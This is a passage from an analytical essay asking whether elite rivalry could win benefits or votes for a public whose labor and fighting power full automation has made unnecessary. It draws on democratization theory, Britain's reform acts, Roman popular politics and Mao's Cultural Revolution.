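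In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites redistribute money when the public often threatens revolt, and extend the vote when it does so only occasionally. They use this result to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state without becoming a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

The model assumes that nobody can take the vote back, although white elites in the American South later took it from Black voters. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) points out that the model also sets aside the question of why anyone would join a revolution. Rebels risk injury and prison, while people who stay at home enjoy the benefits anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid this problem by assuming that the rebels can deny those people a share.

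Once machines do all the fighting, the rich have no reason to offer the poor money or votes. Before then, as revolts become rarer, occasional payments are worth less to the poor, who have to demand something more durable while they still can. The model implies that a public whose strength is fading has more reason to demand rights, and a better chance of getting them, than one that can regularly threaten revolt.

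### Elites who wanted better services

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that a majority within the elite may want more voters even without a threat from people who can't vote, because politicians with a small electorate spend public money on favors.

In a simple example, a country has 100 people who each own 1 unit of wealth, and only 50 of them can vote. A public service, such as clean water, would cost all 100 units and be worth 3 to each person. One party promises the service. Its rival promises instead to tax everyone and pay slightly more than 3 to each of 33 voters. Those 33 are a majority of the 50, so the rival wins, and everyone else pays the tax and gets nothing. If all 100 people could vote, 33 would not be a majority, and both parties would promise the service. The favored 33 would be about as well off, and the other 17 original voters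 would get 3 instead of nothing. A voter who did not know which group he would be in would favor extending the vote.

In a more realistic version of the model, some of the elite lose from extending the vote, but a majority still supports it if public services are valuable enough. Lizzeri and Persico think this happened in Britain as its cities grew. In the 1830s, life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years, and diseases that started in the poor east of London killed people in the rich west. The share of public spending that went through local governments rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, filtered water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell from 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century, which would be surprising if the elite were using redistribution to prevent a revolution.

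Acemoglu and Robinson emphasize later changes. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Their account and Lizzeri and Persico's may each be right about different decades. Lizzeri and Persico do not deny that there was pressure from below. They say only that their explanation does not require it.

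Their mechanism could therefore survive full automation only if the elite still wanted services that everyone shares. If the water were worth 1.5 to each person instead of 3, a party could defeat it even with everyone voting, by paying slightly more than 1.5 to 66 of the 100. New voters would then only take a share of the money, so existing voters would want to keep them out. An elite with private substitutes might well value public services that little. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, a study of Britain's 1832 reform, describes a wider group of theories in which elites share the vote only when they cannot pay for a valuable project by themselves, but the owners of a fully automated economy could pay for almost anything by themselves.

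### New voters and new owners

*Partisan Competition, Growth, and the Franchise* (Llavador and Oxoby, 2005) gives the explanation closest to the reply from elite rivalry. In Lizzeri and Persico's summary of an earlier version, a government needs a majority of voters to approve its taxes but can change who votes without their approval. A party can therefore create a majority by giving the vote to people who want the same taxes it does.

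A party could still gain by extending the vote after full automation if its rivals accept the count, because its new supporters need only vote. But it has no reason to admit people who disagree with it. If AI made persuasion easy, extending the vote would also be less attractive, because the party could change existing voters' minds instead and could not be sure that its rival wouldn't win over the new ones.

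Ansell and Samuels (2014) argue in *Inequality and Democratization* that newly rich merchants and manufacturers press for representative government because they fear a state that can seize their property more than they fear the poor. Owners of AI companies might feel the same about a government that could take their machines. But they would want protection for themselves, and a parliament of owners would be enough to provide it. In terms of selectorate theory, that would add hundreds of people rather than millions to the winning coalition.

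Newly rich people have not always welcomed poorer voters. Acemoglu and Robinson find little sign that Britain's middle classes wanted workers to have the vote. Lord Elcho, a leading opponent of reform in the 1860s, warned that reform meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich".

### Athens in 508 BC

Around 508 BC, two aristocrats, Cleisthenes and Isagoras, competed for control of Athens. The Greek historian Herodotus, writing some decades later, says that Cleisthenes was losing and took the common people into his faction. Isagoras asked Cleomenes, a king of Sparta, for help. Cleomenes arrived with a small force and expelled 700 households, then tried to dissolve the city's council and hand power to 300 of Isagoras's supporters. The council resisted, so he and Isagoras seized the Acropolis, the citadel above the city. A crowd of Athenians besieged them for two days, and on the third day the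 Spartans left under a truce. Cleisthenes returned, and his reforms divided the citizens into ten new tribes, each of which supplied 50 members of a new council of 500.

This looks like a clear case of outbidding. Cleisthenes turned to the people because he was losing, and Herodotus mentions no popular uprising forcing him to. But their support was useful because they could fight. If Isagoras had held the Acropolis with machines, the crowd could not have driven him out, and Cleisthenes would have gained little by winning them over.

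The story of Cleisthenes depends on a few short passages by ancient authors who were not there. Athenian citizens also already had an assembly, so he is better described as giving ordinary people a larger part in politics than as giving them the vote.

### Britain in 1832 and 1867

In 1830, farm workers in southern and eastern England smashed threshing machines and burned barns in the Swing riots. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested whether the riots helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832. They compared the number of riots within ten kilometers of each English constituency with the results of the 1831 election. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform. The voters were mostly men of property, so the finding suggests that violence by people without the vote changed voters' minds.

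Fear was not the only influence. In a separate study, *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, Aidt and Franck examined how members of Parliament voted on the act. They found that reform had some popular support, and they found only limited evidence for the theory that economic development brings democracy. Lizzeri and Persico mention a historian who thinks the threat of revolution was a bluff by radical politicians. Such a bluff can succeed when nobody knows how a revolt would end, but few people would believe a threat to revolt against an automated army.

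The 1867 act is the better test of rivalry, because the two parties had recently colluded. Between 1859 and 1865, the Liberal prime minister, Lord Palmerston, and the Conservative leader, Lord Derby, kept the question of extending the vote out of Parliament. Palmerston died in 1865, and the following year a new Liberal government proposed a modest extension. The Conservatives and some right-wing Liberals defeated it, and Derby and Benjamin Disraeli formed a government with 290 seats against 360.

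In July 1866, a demonstration for reform in London's Hyde Park turned into a riot. Disraeli first offered less than the Liberals had, and when he saw that this would not pass, he switched to a bill more radical than theirs. It passed with Liberal votes. The electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and workers became the majority in every urban constituency.

Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that Disraeli was trying to win votes with the Reform Act of 1867. The Conservatives lost the election of 1868, and the act increased the number of voters by 145% in the boroughs but only 45% in the counties, where Conservative support was concentrated. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that both parties thought reform was inevitable and that each wanted to design it.

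The election result is weak evidence, since a plan can fail, and the Conservatives did win a majority in 1874. The figures for boroughs and counties are stronger evidence. But the Conservatives were also competing with the Liberals when they tried to limit the damage, because they feared that the Liberals would pass a reform on their own terms and move more seats from the counties to the towns. Competition probably helps to explain why the final act went further than the Liberals' bill, although the Hyde Park riot came between the two and may account for some of the difference.

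The period from 1859 to 1865 is more informative, because the same parties were rivals then but there was little agitation for reform. Their leaders agreed to leave the issue alone. Rivalry widened the vote only once there was pressure from outside Parliament. One episode is not conclusive, especially as Palmerston personally opposed reform, but it suggests that rivalry alone may not be enough.

### How often rivalry was enough

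In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) compared the main theories with the history of 270 moves toward democracy between 1800 and 2015, using eight definitions of democratization and more than 2,000 sources. On average across the definitions, rulers deliberately chose democracy in 23% of cases. In another 3%, they lost power without making any clear error. In the remaining 74%, at least one mistake by the rulers probably helped bring about democracy.

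The table shows how often each theory of deliberate choice probably fit the evidence. Some cases fit more than one theory, and 29% fit at least one. The last column gives a judgment about how each mechanism would work after full automation.

| Why rulers shared power | Average share of cases | Could it work without labor or fighters? |
|---|---|---|
| To end a long deadlock between groups | 16% | Only between groups that can still hurt each other |
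| To prevent a revolution by committing to redistribution | 5% | No |
| To win voters from a rival | 5% | Yes, if rivals accept election results |
| To motivate people to fight | 5% | No |
| To reduce patronage | 2% | Yes, if the elite wants public services |

Rivals settled about three times as often as one of them recruited new voters to beat the other. Some of these settlements ended deadlocks between elites and the masses, so not all were bargains among elites.

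Competition for voters fit 3–8% of transitions, depending on the definition. Treisman's examples include Britain's 1884 reform, which one minister expected to give the Liberals a majority, and Sweden's 1911 reform. Demonstrations preceded both. Historians mention popular mobilization before 75–84% of all the transitions. Treisman does not report the share for transitions that fit the voter-competition theory, but if it was similar, competition for voters without popular mobilization would explain only about 1% of all transitions.

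That is a rough figure, and it may be too low for small reforms. The case list in the online appendix to *Democracy by mistake* has British entries for 1832, 1885 and 1918 but not for 1867. Parties may recruit new voters most often through gradual extensions like the one in 1867. Even so, Treisman cites Przeworski's work on 348 extensions of the vote, which found that they were more frequent after unrest.

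Identifying a mistake also takes judgment, which hindsight can influence. As a check, an assistant separately classified 14 of the cases and, like Treisman, attributed 12 of them to mistakes. Treisman studied only transitions that happened, so his figures cannot show how often rivalry or blunders left a dictatorship in place.

Elite divisions mattered more often by weakening a ruler than by leading someone to bid for votes. Rulers needlessly lost the support of civilian allies in 12–22% of cases and of the army or security services in 19–30%. In Kenya in 2002, President Daniel arap Moi chose an inexperienced successor over senior figures in his party, who defected, and the opposition won the election. Voters gained from the split because the defectors could contest an election. Full automation would end the danger of mutiny by soldiers, but a split like Kenya's could still matter wherever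 elections decided who governed.

Even where nobody rebelled, all these elites were dealing with people who could work and fight. The nearest case of a group gaining the vote without posing a threat may be British women, who won it in 1918 and 1928. Acemoglu and Robinson note that the suffragettes' sabotage never seriously threatened revolution, and they attribute the reform mostly to changing values. They add that giving women the vote did not greatly increase redistribution from rich to poor, so it cost the elite little. A public that lived entirely on transfers would be much more expensive to enfranchise, because it would have a strong reason to vote for larger ones.

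## Rome: politicians who bid for the city poor

In the last century of the Roman Republic, ambitious senators competed for the support of people whose labor they could largely do without. The great fortunes came from conquest, the provinces and large estates. Appian explains in *The Civil Wars* (Ancient History Sourcebook) that landowners preferred slaves as farm workers because the army could call up free men. Many poor citizens in the capital lived on casual work and small trade, and a strike by them would have annoyed the senators without touching most of their income. The city poor are therefore a closer match than Victorian factory workers for a public after full automation. The match is imperfect because Rome still recruited soldiers from its poorer citizens and a Roman crowd could do real damage.

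### Going around the Senate

The Senate, a council of some 300 men, most of whom had held public office, dominated policy but could not make law. Millar's *The Crowd in Rome in the Late Republic* emphasizes that an officeholder who wanted a law had to leave the Senate house and propose it to the people in the Forum, the city's main square. The tribunes, ten officials whom the common people (the plebs) elected each year, did this most often. Citizens voted in 35 groups called tribes, and a bill passed once 18 tribes had approved it.

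In the weeks before a vote, the sponsor held public meetings called *contiones*. He spoke loudly for the bill and brought in influential friends to do the same, according to ACOUP's *How to Roman Republic 101, Part II* (2023). Any one tribune could veto the bill, so the Senate usually defended itself by finding a friendly tribune to do so.

Romans called politicians who worked this way *populares*, roughly "supporters of the people". Cicero, in *Pro Sestio*, a court speech of 56 BC, contrasted them with the *optimates*, or "best men", whom he supported. Neither group was a party, and historians still argue over whether the labels stood for any shared beliefs. The *populares* came from the same class as their opponents. Tiberius Gracchus, the first famous one, was a grandson of the general who defeated Hannibal.

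### Land, 133 BC

Rome owned a great deal of farmland it had taken in war, and rich men had occupied most of it. An old law limited each holder to 500 iugera, about 300 acres, but almost everybody ignored it. As tribune in 133 BC, Tiberius proposed to enforce the limit, with an extra 250 iugera for each son, and to give the rest to poor citizens in plots they could not sell. A summary of Livy's history, *Periochae 56-60*, gives the limit as 1,000 iugera, which fits the rules Appian describes for a man with two sons.

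Plutarch's *Life of Tiberius Gracchus* names a consul, the chief priest and the senior member of the Senate among the men who advised Tiberius on the bill. It also repeats several stories about his motives. In one, he came home from a campaign to find that a rival advocate had overtaken him in reputation, and he wanted a bold measure to regain the lead. Appian says that he wanted more men fit for the army. Both writers lived more than two centuries later, so the motives are uncertain, but the need for soldiers makes this the least informative bid about a public without military value.

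Opposition led Tiberius Gracchus to make his offer to the poor more generous. The first version of his land bill compensated the rich for land they were holding illegally. When they persuaded another tribune, Marcus Octavius, to veto it, Tiberius dropped the compensation. He sealed the treasury, forbade other officials to do public business, and finally asked the assembly to vote Octavius out of office. Seventeen tribes had voted against Octavius when Tiberius stopped to beg him to give way. Octavius refused, the eighteenth tribe's vote removed him, and the land bill passed.

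Tiberius then ran for a second term. Appian says his supporters in the countryside were busy with the harvest, so he had to rely on voters in the city. Plutarch puts his following at no more than 3,000. On election day a group of senators and their attendants broke up the meeting with clubs and the legs of smashed benches, and killed Tiberius and more than 300 others.

The Senate then stopped opposing land distribution and let the people elect a replacement for Tiberius on the three-man commission that ran it. Rome's Italian allies soon complained about the commission's surveys, and the Senate transferred land disputes to one of the consuls. He found the work difficult and left for a war in Illyria, across the Adriatic. With no one to hear cases, the program stalled without being repealed.

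### Grain and colonies, 123–122 BC

Tiberius's brother Gaius became tribune in 123 BC and passed a law requiring the state to sell grain to citizens every month at a low fixed price. Theodor Mommsen's nineteenth-century history, reproduced by Ellopos, gives the terms as five modii (about 33 kilograms) at 6⅓ asses (small bronze coins) per modius. Appian describes the law as buying the plebs.

Gaius also sought the support of the equites, rich men outside the Senate, by making them jurors in the courts that tried senators. Appian says they replaced the senators there, while Plutarch, in *Life of Caius Gracchus*, says that 300 of them joined the 300 senators. On either account, the equites gained more from Gaius than the plebs did. The poor's cheap grain depended on the next vote, but jurors could convict a senator who crossed them, and Appian thought that real power had passed to the equites.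 When a politician needs allies, other members of the elite may demand more than the public does and get something harder to take back.

Gaius then proposed to give the vote to Rome's Latin and Italian allies. Appian says he did this partly so that they could help pass his bills. Supporters came to Rome from all over Italy. The Senate had the consuls order everyone without a vote to stay at least forty stadia, about seven kilometers, from the city during the voting.

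The Senate's other response is the clearest case of outbidding in the ancient world. It recruited one of Gaius's fellow tribunes, Livius Drusus, to offer the people more than Gaius did:

| | Gaius Gracchus | Livius Drusus, for the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| New colonies | Two, for citizens of good standing | Twelve, each for 3,000 needy citizens |
| Rent on public land given to the poor | Payable to the treasury | None |
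| Latin allies | The vote | No flogging, even in the army |
| Who would run the projects | Mostly Gaius | Other men |

Drusus told the crowds that the Senate had approved everything. Plutarch concluded that the senators had never minded the measures and only wanted to destroy Gaius. While Gaius spent seventy days in Africa laying out a colony on the site of Carthage, Drusus won over Gaius's supporters, and according to Appian people began to jeer at Gaius's plans. Gaius failed to win a third term, although some said his colleagues had falsified the count.

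Drusus's twelve colonies would have settled 36,000 people, but few if any seem to have been founded. Plutarch says that the only good to come of Drusus's measures was a friendlier feeling toward the Senate. The Senate had matched Gaius Gracchus's offers within months, as factions that can see each other's offers tend to do, and it did not have to keep its promises once he was gone.

In 121 BC the consul Opimius began repealing Gaius's laws. A brawl left one of the consul's attendants dead, and the Senate told Opimius to save the city. His Cretan archers did most to break up Gaius's followers, and Plutarch puts the dead at 3,000. As Gaius ran for the river, onlookers cheered him on as if at a race, but nobody would lend him a horse.

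### The grain dole, 62 and 58 BC

Cheap grain outlasted the politician who introduced it, with interruptions. The general Sulla, who ruled as dictator from 82 BC, seems to have ended it. In 78 BC a consul restored the ration of five modii, and an ancient writer quoted by Mommsen says that nobody resisted. Mommsen guessed that about 40,000 people qualified in the 70s BC.

The next large increase came from Cato the Younger, an enemy of the *populares* and a rigid defender of the Senate's authority. At the end of 63 BC the Senate had several men executed for plotting a coup, and some senators suspected Julius Caesar of involvement. When a Senate meeting that Caesar was attending ran late, a crowd surrounded the building and demanded that the senators let him go. Cato persuaded his colleagues to extend the grain distribution to the landless poor. Plutarch's *Life of Cato the Younger* puts the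 cost at 1,250 talents a year, and his life of Caesar gives the same sum as 7.5 million drachmas. It is unclear whether this was the cost of the whole scheme or only of the extension. Plutarch says the measure ended the danger. Cato was outbidding Caesar, but Plutarch says he also feared a revolution by the poor.

Caesar replied as consul in 59 BC with a law that divided most of Campania, some of the best farmland in Italy, among the poor. Only Cato spoke against it, and Caesar ordered his attendants to take him to prison.

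In 58 BC Publius Clodius, a nobleman who had become a plebeian so that he could be tribune, made the grain free, so no rival could offer a lower price. Cicero complained that this cost nearly a fifth of the state's revenue, though he had a grudge, since Clodius had driven him into exile. Clodius also legalized neighborhood and trade clubs that the Senate had banned, and enrolled many new ones. The clubs gave him a permanent organization that could put men on the street, which the Gracchi had lacked. He used it as an independent source of power until a rival's gang killed him in 52 BC.

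### What the plebs gave in return

Once a bill reached the assembly, it nearly always passed. Mouritsen's *Leaders and Masses in the Roman Republic* (2017) finds only five or six credible rejections between 209 and 104 BC, and none securely documented in the following century. Opponents had to stop the vote or undo it afterwards, by veto, religious objection, violence or annulment. A bidder needed few supporters to win a vote. If 10,000 citizens voted and the tribes were equal in size, about 2,600 people could carry a law, with 144 votes in each of 18 of the 35 tribes.

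Whoever held the Forum decided who could speak and vote there. People slept outside Tiberius Gracchus's house to guard him, and the crowd at the Senate house helped win the grain dole of 62 BC. In January 57 BC the assembly was due to vote on bringing Cicero back from exile. The bill's sponsor arrived before dawn, but his opponents had already occupied the Forum. But crowds were easier to replace than voters, because trained fighters could hold a square as well as a few thousand shopkeepers could. Cicero says that a gladiator enrolled men for Clodius's new clubs.

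Politicians judged one another's standing by the applause each received at public meetings and games. In one letter, Cicero scorned the "wretched starveling rabble" that came to meetings and lived off the treasury, but he was also pleased that these people cheered him at the games. They cheered because they thought he was a friend of Pompey, Rome's leading general.

Votes were the hardest of the three to replace, because only citizens could cast them and a faction could not pass laws without them. But votes settled a contest only as long as the losers accepted the result.

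### How much the people mattered

Historians disagree about whether any of this amounted to popular power. Fergus Millar started the modern debate by arguing that Rome was a kind of democracy, because politicians had to win elections and carry laws in front of a crowd. By his count, nearly a million adult men could vote in Cicero's time, but only by coming to Rome.

Mouritsen replies that hardly any of Millar's million citizens came to vote. The Comitium, the assembly's old meeting place, probably held about 3,900 voters, and even in the larger Forum a turnout of 10,000, about 1% of the million, would have taken too long to process. Estimates of the capacity of the Saepta, the enclosure where citizens elected the higher officials, run from 20,000 to 70,000. Bestref's *Elections in the Roman Republic* reports that Mouritsen favors a turnout of 1–3%, while Robert Morstein-Marx thinks it could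 hardly have passed 10% even on the biggest occasions. *Rural voters in Roman elections* says that the evidence as a whole cannot show whether high or low turnout was normal.

Some scholars think the people had their influence in the *contiones* (public meetings) instead, because a sponsor would drop any bill the crowd disliked. Mouritsen doubts this because the official who called the meeting chose the speakers, the audience could only shout, and the people who came to vote weeks later might not be the same ones. He also thinks the poor could seldom afford a day away from work, so the rich usually filled the meetings.

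Mouritsen accepts that after 133 BC, laws against the Senate's vital interests passed almost as regularly as laws it approved, because some senators broke ranks and brought in poorer voters. In *The People's Voice and the Speakers' Platform*, a 2004 review of books by Mouritsen and Morstein-Marx, Yakobson asks how the assemblies could have changed so much almost overnight if the people had counted for so little before. He suggests a longer development, pointing to Gaius Flaminius, who carried a land law against the Senate in 232 BC and later became consul. Senators had always competed with each other, and this sometimes pushed one of them to appeal to the people.

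Morstein-Marx takes a middle position. He thinks the audiences really were ordinary people and knew a good deal about politics, but he argues that the speeches taught them to support aristocratic rule. That would make the *contio* an early form of winning support by persuasion.

Low turnout would strengthen the case for elite rivalry in one respect, because it would mean that politicians courted far more people than they needed to pass a law. They could have bribed a few thousand voters and ignored everyone else. Bribery was common at elections, but grain laws came to cover hundreds of thousands of people. A sponsor could not know who would turn up, and he wanted crowds and applause as well as votes, so he probably did better with an offer open to all.

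### What decided the contest

The assembly could appoint a general but could not force him to obey. In 88 BC the assembly transferred command of a war in the east from Sulla to his rival Marius. Sulla led his army to Rome and overturned the decision. Soldiers in this period depended on their commander more than on the state for plunder and for land when they retired, so many would follow him against the government.

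The treasury spent heavily on both the public and the generals. In 52 BC the Senate made Pompey sole consul and let him keep his provinces and their armies. Plutarch says he received 1,000 talents a year for them, less than Cato's grain had cost. But three years later Pompey's troops and Caesar's fought a civil war, and the people who received the grain had no part in deciding it.

Caesar's gifts in 46 BC, after he won the civil war, show whose support he had needed. Suetonius, in *The Life of Julius Caesar*, says that each foot soldier in the veteran legions received 24,000 sesterces, on top of 2,000 at the start of the war. Each man among the common people received some grain and oil and 400 sesterces, of which Caesar had promised 300 and added 100 for the delay. In total, a soldier got 65 times as much money.

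Caesar also sent officials through the city street by street to revise the grain list, and Suetonius reports that the number of recipients fell from 320,000 to 150,000. Plutarch mistook the drop for the number of people killed in the civil wars, an error that a translator's note on Perseids corrects. Some of those who lost their grain may have received land, since Caesar also founded colonies overseas. Even so, if Mommsen's guess is right, the list had grown about eightfold in under thirty years while politicians competed for the plebs, and Caesar cut it by more than half when he ruled without a rival.

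The assemblies kept meeting under Caesar, who sent each tribe a short note naming the candidates he wanted it to elect. Augustus, his heir, kept the free grain and often gave the people cash, usually 250 to 400 sesterces a man. Suetonius reports in *The Life of Augustus* that on election days Augustus gave 1,000 sesterces to each member of the two tribes he belonged to, so that they would not look for anything from the candidates.

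## Mao's use of students and workers against party rivals

Mao Zedong, chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, did not need the public's votes, as Roman politicians did to pass laws, but he too sought help from outside the elite against his colleagues. In the Cultural Revolution, which he launched in 1966, he encouraged students and then workers to attack party officials. By the end of 1968 he had removed his main rivals, and the army and new local governments had broken up the movement.

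### A chairman who had lost ground

Mao's Great Leap Forward, an attempt to industrialize rapidly, began in 1958 and led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Liu Shaoqi, who replaced Mao as head of state in 1959, oversaw the recovery with colleagues such as Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun. Wemheuer's *The Rebellion of Temporary Workers and the Chinese Cultural Revolution* describes a retreat from many of the Leap's central policies. The government imported grain and moved 26 million people out of the cities so that fewer would be entitled to urban rations.

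Mao was still party chairman, and Lin Biao, the defense minister, was loyal to him. But Liu and Deng ran much of the party's daily business, and Mao distrusted the direction they had taken. Students in Beijing gave him a chance to act in the summer of 1966, when they began denouncing their teachers and university leaders. Liu sent teams of officials to the campuses to control the students. At Tsinghua University, the team confined a student named Kuai Dafu to his dormitory. Thornton's *From Representation to Action and Back Again* quotes the poster he wrote there, which asked whether the team's power represented the students and added that "if it doesn't represent us, then we'll seize power again".

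Mao took the students' side. In *Bombard the Headquarters*, a short text dated August 5, Mao (1966) accused unnamed leaders of suppressing revolutionaries and imposing "a white terror", and linked this to political errors in 1962 and 1964. Party leaders knew he meant Liu, who fell from second to eighth place in the party ranking that month. The party expelled Liu in 1968, and he died in custody a year later.

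On August 8 the party's Central Committee adopted the Sixteen Points, which set out the movement's aims, made officials inside the party a target, and recognized people's right to form their own organizations. According to Cosmonaut's *The Rise and Fall of Participatory Management in the People's Republic* (2026), members of these organizations were to elect their leaders and could recall them at any time.

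### Students, then workers

Mao gave the students permission and practical help. According to Walder and Chu's *Generating a Violent Insurgency* (2020), the state gave the student groups, known as Red Guards, free train travel and money to print newspapers. Mao greeted them at huge rallies in Beijing. In late August, the leadership ordered the police and army not to interfere and warned officials not to resist. This required very little of Mao. Thornton reports that by the end of the year the students had paralyzed the administration in nearly a third of China's provincial capitals.

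Workers joined in November. In Shanghai they founded a citywide rebel organization under Wang Hongwen, a security officer at a cotton mill. When the mayor refused to recognize it, more than a thousand members boarded trains to Beijing to complain. The central government stopped the trains, and a standoff near Anting station blocked the line for over 31 hours. Zhang Chunqiao, a radical sent from Beijing to negotiate, recognized the organization even though the party's top leaders had just told him not to, and Mao supported him.

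Recognition was valuable because it let a group claim to speak for the workers. Thornton describes a worker at another Shanghai mill who supported the existing city leaders and wanted a say in a dispute. An official told him that the other people involved represented organizations, and asked what he represented. He said he would establish one too, and did so two hours later.

By January 1967 strikes had brought much of Shanghai to a halt. On January 6 a coalition of rebel groups overthrew the city government. Thornton says that the rebels mainly wanted to get the railways and the port working again, and that Zhang and his ally Yao Wenyuan suggested the larger idea of workers' rule. Mao praised the takeover, and on January 22 Beijing called on rebels everywhere to seize power.

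*Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* (Walder, 2014) draws on published histories of 2,213 cities and counties. Rebels seized power in almost half of these places in January 1967, and in more than three-quarters by the end of March.

In February the Shanghai rebels named their new government the Shanghai People's Commune, after the Paris Commune of 1871. Mao preferred a "revolutionary committee", in which rebels shared power with army officers and some of the officials they had overthrown. Shanghai adopted this arrangement within three weeks, with Zhang in charge and Wang as one of his deputies.

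### From Wuhan to the villages

On January 28 Mao had ordered the army to support the rebels, and by the end of March it had intervened in 70% of localities. But commanders did not always support the rebels that Beijing preferred. In Wuhan, General Chen Zaidao favored a coalition called the Million Heroes, which opposed the more radical groups. In July 1967 envoys from Beijing told him that he had backed the wrong side. Soldiers and members of the Million Heroes seized one of the envoys, Wang Li, while Mao was staying in the city. Mao flew to Shanghai, and Beijing secured Wang's release and dismissed Chen.

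Radicals then urged the rebels to attack disloyal generals as they had attacked party officials. Mao allowed this for only a few weeks. By early September the leadership had detained Wang Li and forbidden rebels to take weapons from the army. Mao could govern for a time without the old party organization, but only if he kept the army.

Mao turned on the students a year later. Kuai Dafu's faction had spent months fighting a rival group at Tsinghua. On July 27, 1968, he sent about 30,000 workers and soldiers to the campus, and students killed five of them. Early the next morning he met Kuai and other Red Guard leaders and told them he had given the order. Similar teams took control of other universities. In December Mao instructed educated young people to go and learn from the peasants. Over the next decade the state sent well over ten million of them to the countryside, where some waited years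 for permission to return.

### How local factions formed

The rebels in most places soon split into two armed camps. Officials and workers fought on both sides, and different branches of the army sometimes supported opposite factions in the same region. Walder and Chu reject the earlier scholarly view that one side consisted of people who had done well under the old order and the other of people who had not.

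One explanation traces the split among rebels to the power seizures. Small groups of classmates or colleagues had formed loose alliances against local officials. Whichever alliance seized power first left other rebels out, and the excluded groups denounced the takeover as a sham. When soldiers arrived, their commander had to decide whose claim to accept. The groups he accepted defended the army, and those he rejected opposed it. On this account, his decision shaped people's allegiances more than their class or job did.

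Fighting spread after April 1967, when Beijing forbade the army to arrest rebels or use force against them. Army units gave weapons to the factions they favored, while opposing factions raided military compounds. For 1967 and 1968, Walder and Chu count 3,943 reported battles between factions and only 596 rebel attacks on government offices. The battles became deadlier the longer they lasted, because each side feared revenge if the other controlled the new local government.

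Officials did more than students and workers to bring down local governments. In Stanford News' *China's Cultural Revolution was a power grab from within the government* (2019), Walder says that officials in most places formed their own rebel groups and overthrew their superiors before students and workers revolted in large numbers. Walder and Chu think these officials were trying to protect themselves, since staying loyal to a local leader was dangerous once Beijing had declared such leaders legitimate targets. Mao's appeal to the public therefore worked partly by frightening officials into turning on each other.

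### Who caused the deaths

Walder estimates that 1.1–1.6 million people died between 1966 and 1971, and that 22–30 million suffered some form of direct persecution. The local histories report only 232,799 deaths, but many describe violence without giving a number. Walder compared the histories with unpublished reports, mostly from inside the party, and found that the histories often left out most of the deaths. In 17 localities outside Guangxi, a region with unusually many killings, the histories included on average about 27% of the deaths in the unpublished reports. Adjusting for this gives the lower end of his range, and applying the death rate in those 17 places to the whole country gives the upper end. He later learned of two internal party investigations, which reportedly put the toll at 1.2 million and 1.7 million.

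In *The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside*, Walder and Su (2003) estimated that 750,000 to 1.5 million people died in rural areas alone, most of them after the popular rebellion had ended.

The local histories link 176,226 deaths to particular events.

| Cause | Reported deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Battles between rebel factions | 30,937 | 18% |
| Other actions by rebels | 6,109 | 3% |
| "Cleansing the Class Ranks" campaign | 96,109 | 55% |
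| Other actions by the authorities | 34,269 | 19% |
| Responsibility unclear | 8,802 | 5% |

The authorities caused about three-quarters of the deaths. The new revolutionary committees and the army carried out the Cleansing campaign, mostly in 1968 and 1969, to find supposed class enemies. Victims were executed, died under interrogation or killed themselves. Walder assumes that the local histories report killings by rebels and by the authorities about equally well. If they don't, they probably understate the authorities' share, since local governments wrote them and official accounts emphasize the chaos the rebels caused.

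The rivalry also harmed people who took no part in it. The rebels destroyed the old local governments, and the new ones killed far more people than the rebels had.

### Instruments, or people with demands of their own

Many historians think Mao simply used the crowds. Ramzy (2016), in *China's Cultural Revolution, Explained*, calls the movement "fundamentally about elite politics". Thornton cites the historian He Shu, who argues that Zhang and Yao repeatedly blocked Shanghai workers' attempts to overthrow the city's party leaders because they wanted to control any takeover themselves. The movement also grew and shrank largely on orders from Beijing. By the end of 1966, for example, the leadership had ended the free train travel that helped rebels in different cities work together.

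Others give the participants more credit. The philosopher Alessandro Russo, whom Thornton also cites, sees the Shanghai Commune as the workers' experiment in organizing themselves without the party's approval. Jiang Hongsheng of Peking University argues that the power seizures did create governments like the Paris Commune, though with important differences.

The temporary workers are the best test, because they had a demand that did not come from Mao. Permanent workers in state companies had a job for life, cheap housing and free health care. After the famine, the government held down the cost of these benefits by hiring more people on short contracts. Wemheuer reports that at the end of 1965 China had over 33 million permanent workers, 3.18 million urban contract workers and another two million villagers whom factories had hired temporarily. In late 1966 many temporary workers joined the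 rebels and demanded permanent jobs. They blamed Liu, who had promoted the contract system, although the whole party leadership had supported it.

For a few weeks, workers received offers from both sides. The old Shanghai government gave in to strikers' demands for higher wages, welfare and public housing. On December 26 Jiang Qing, Mao's wife and a leading radical, met a national organization of temporary workers and said that the contract system should end. On January 2, 1967, the organization, the Ministry of Labor and the official trade union federation jointly announced the system's abolition.

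Both offers soon collapsed. Once the radicals controlled Shanghai, they condemned wage demands as "economism" and called the old government's concessions a trick to sabotage the revolution. Beijing ordered national rebel organizations to disband. On February 17, it declared that the joint announcement, made 46 days earlier, had no legal force. *China's Cultural Revolution, 1966-1969*, a collection of documents, includes the terms, which entitled temporary workers to the wages they were owed but required them to return to work on their old contracts.

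In 1971 the government banned temporary labor for year-round jobs, and more than eight million of some nine million temporary workers became permanent. Wemheuer calls this a "deferred success" for the rebels. He concedes that no document links the decision to their protests, and by then the rebels had no organizations left to apply pressure. He may still be right that the leaders remembered 1966, but the leaders were free to choose whether and when to act.

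Both readings are partly right, since Mao created the opening and some people used it for their own purposes. But the temporary workers won offers when strikes were halting China's main industrial city and two groups of leaders were competing to control it, so their success is weak evidence about people whose work nobody needs.

The students are a closer match to people after full automation, because their schools could close without stopping any factory. They gained only a few months of travel, importance and freedom to attack their elders, and many later suffered in the purges or spent years in villages. Permanent workers also gained little. Their wages barely rose and they lost their bonuses, though factories also stopped cutting pay for poor work.

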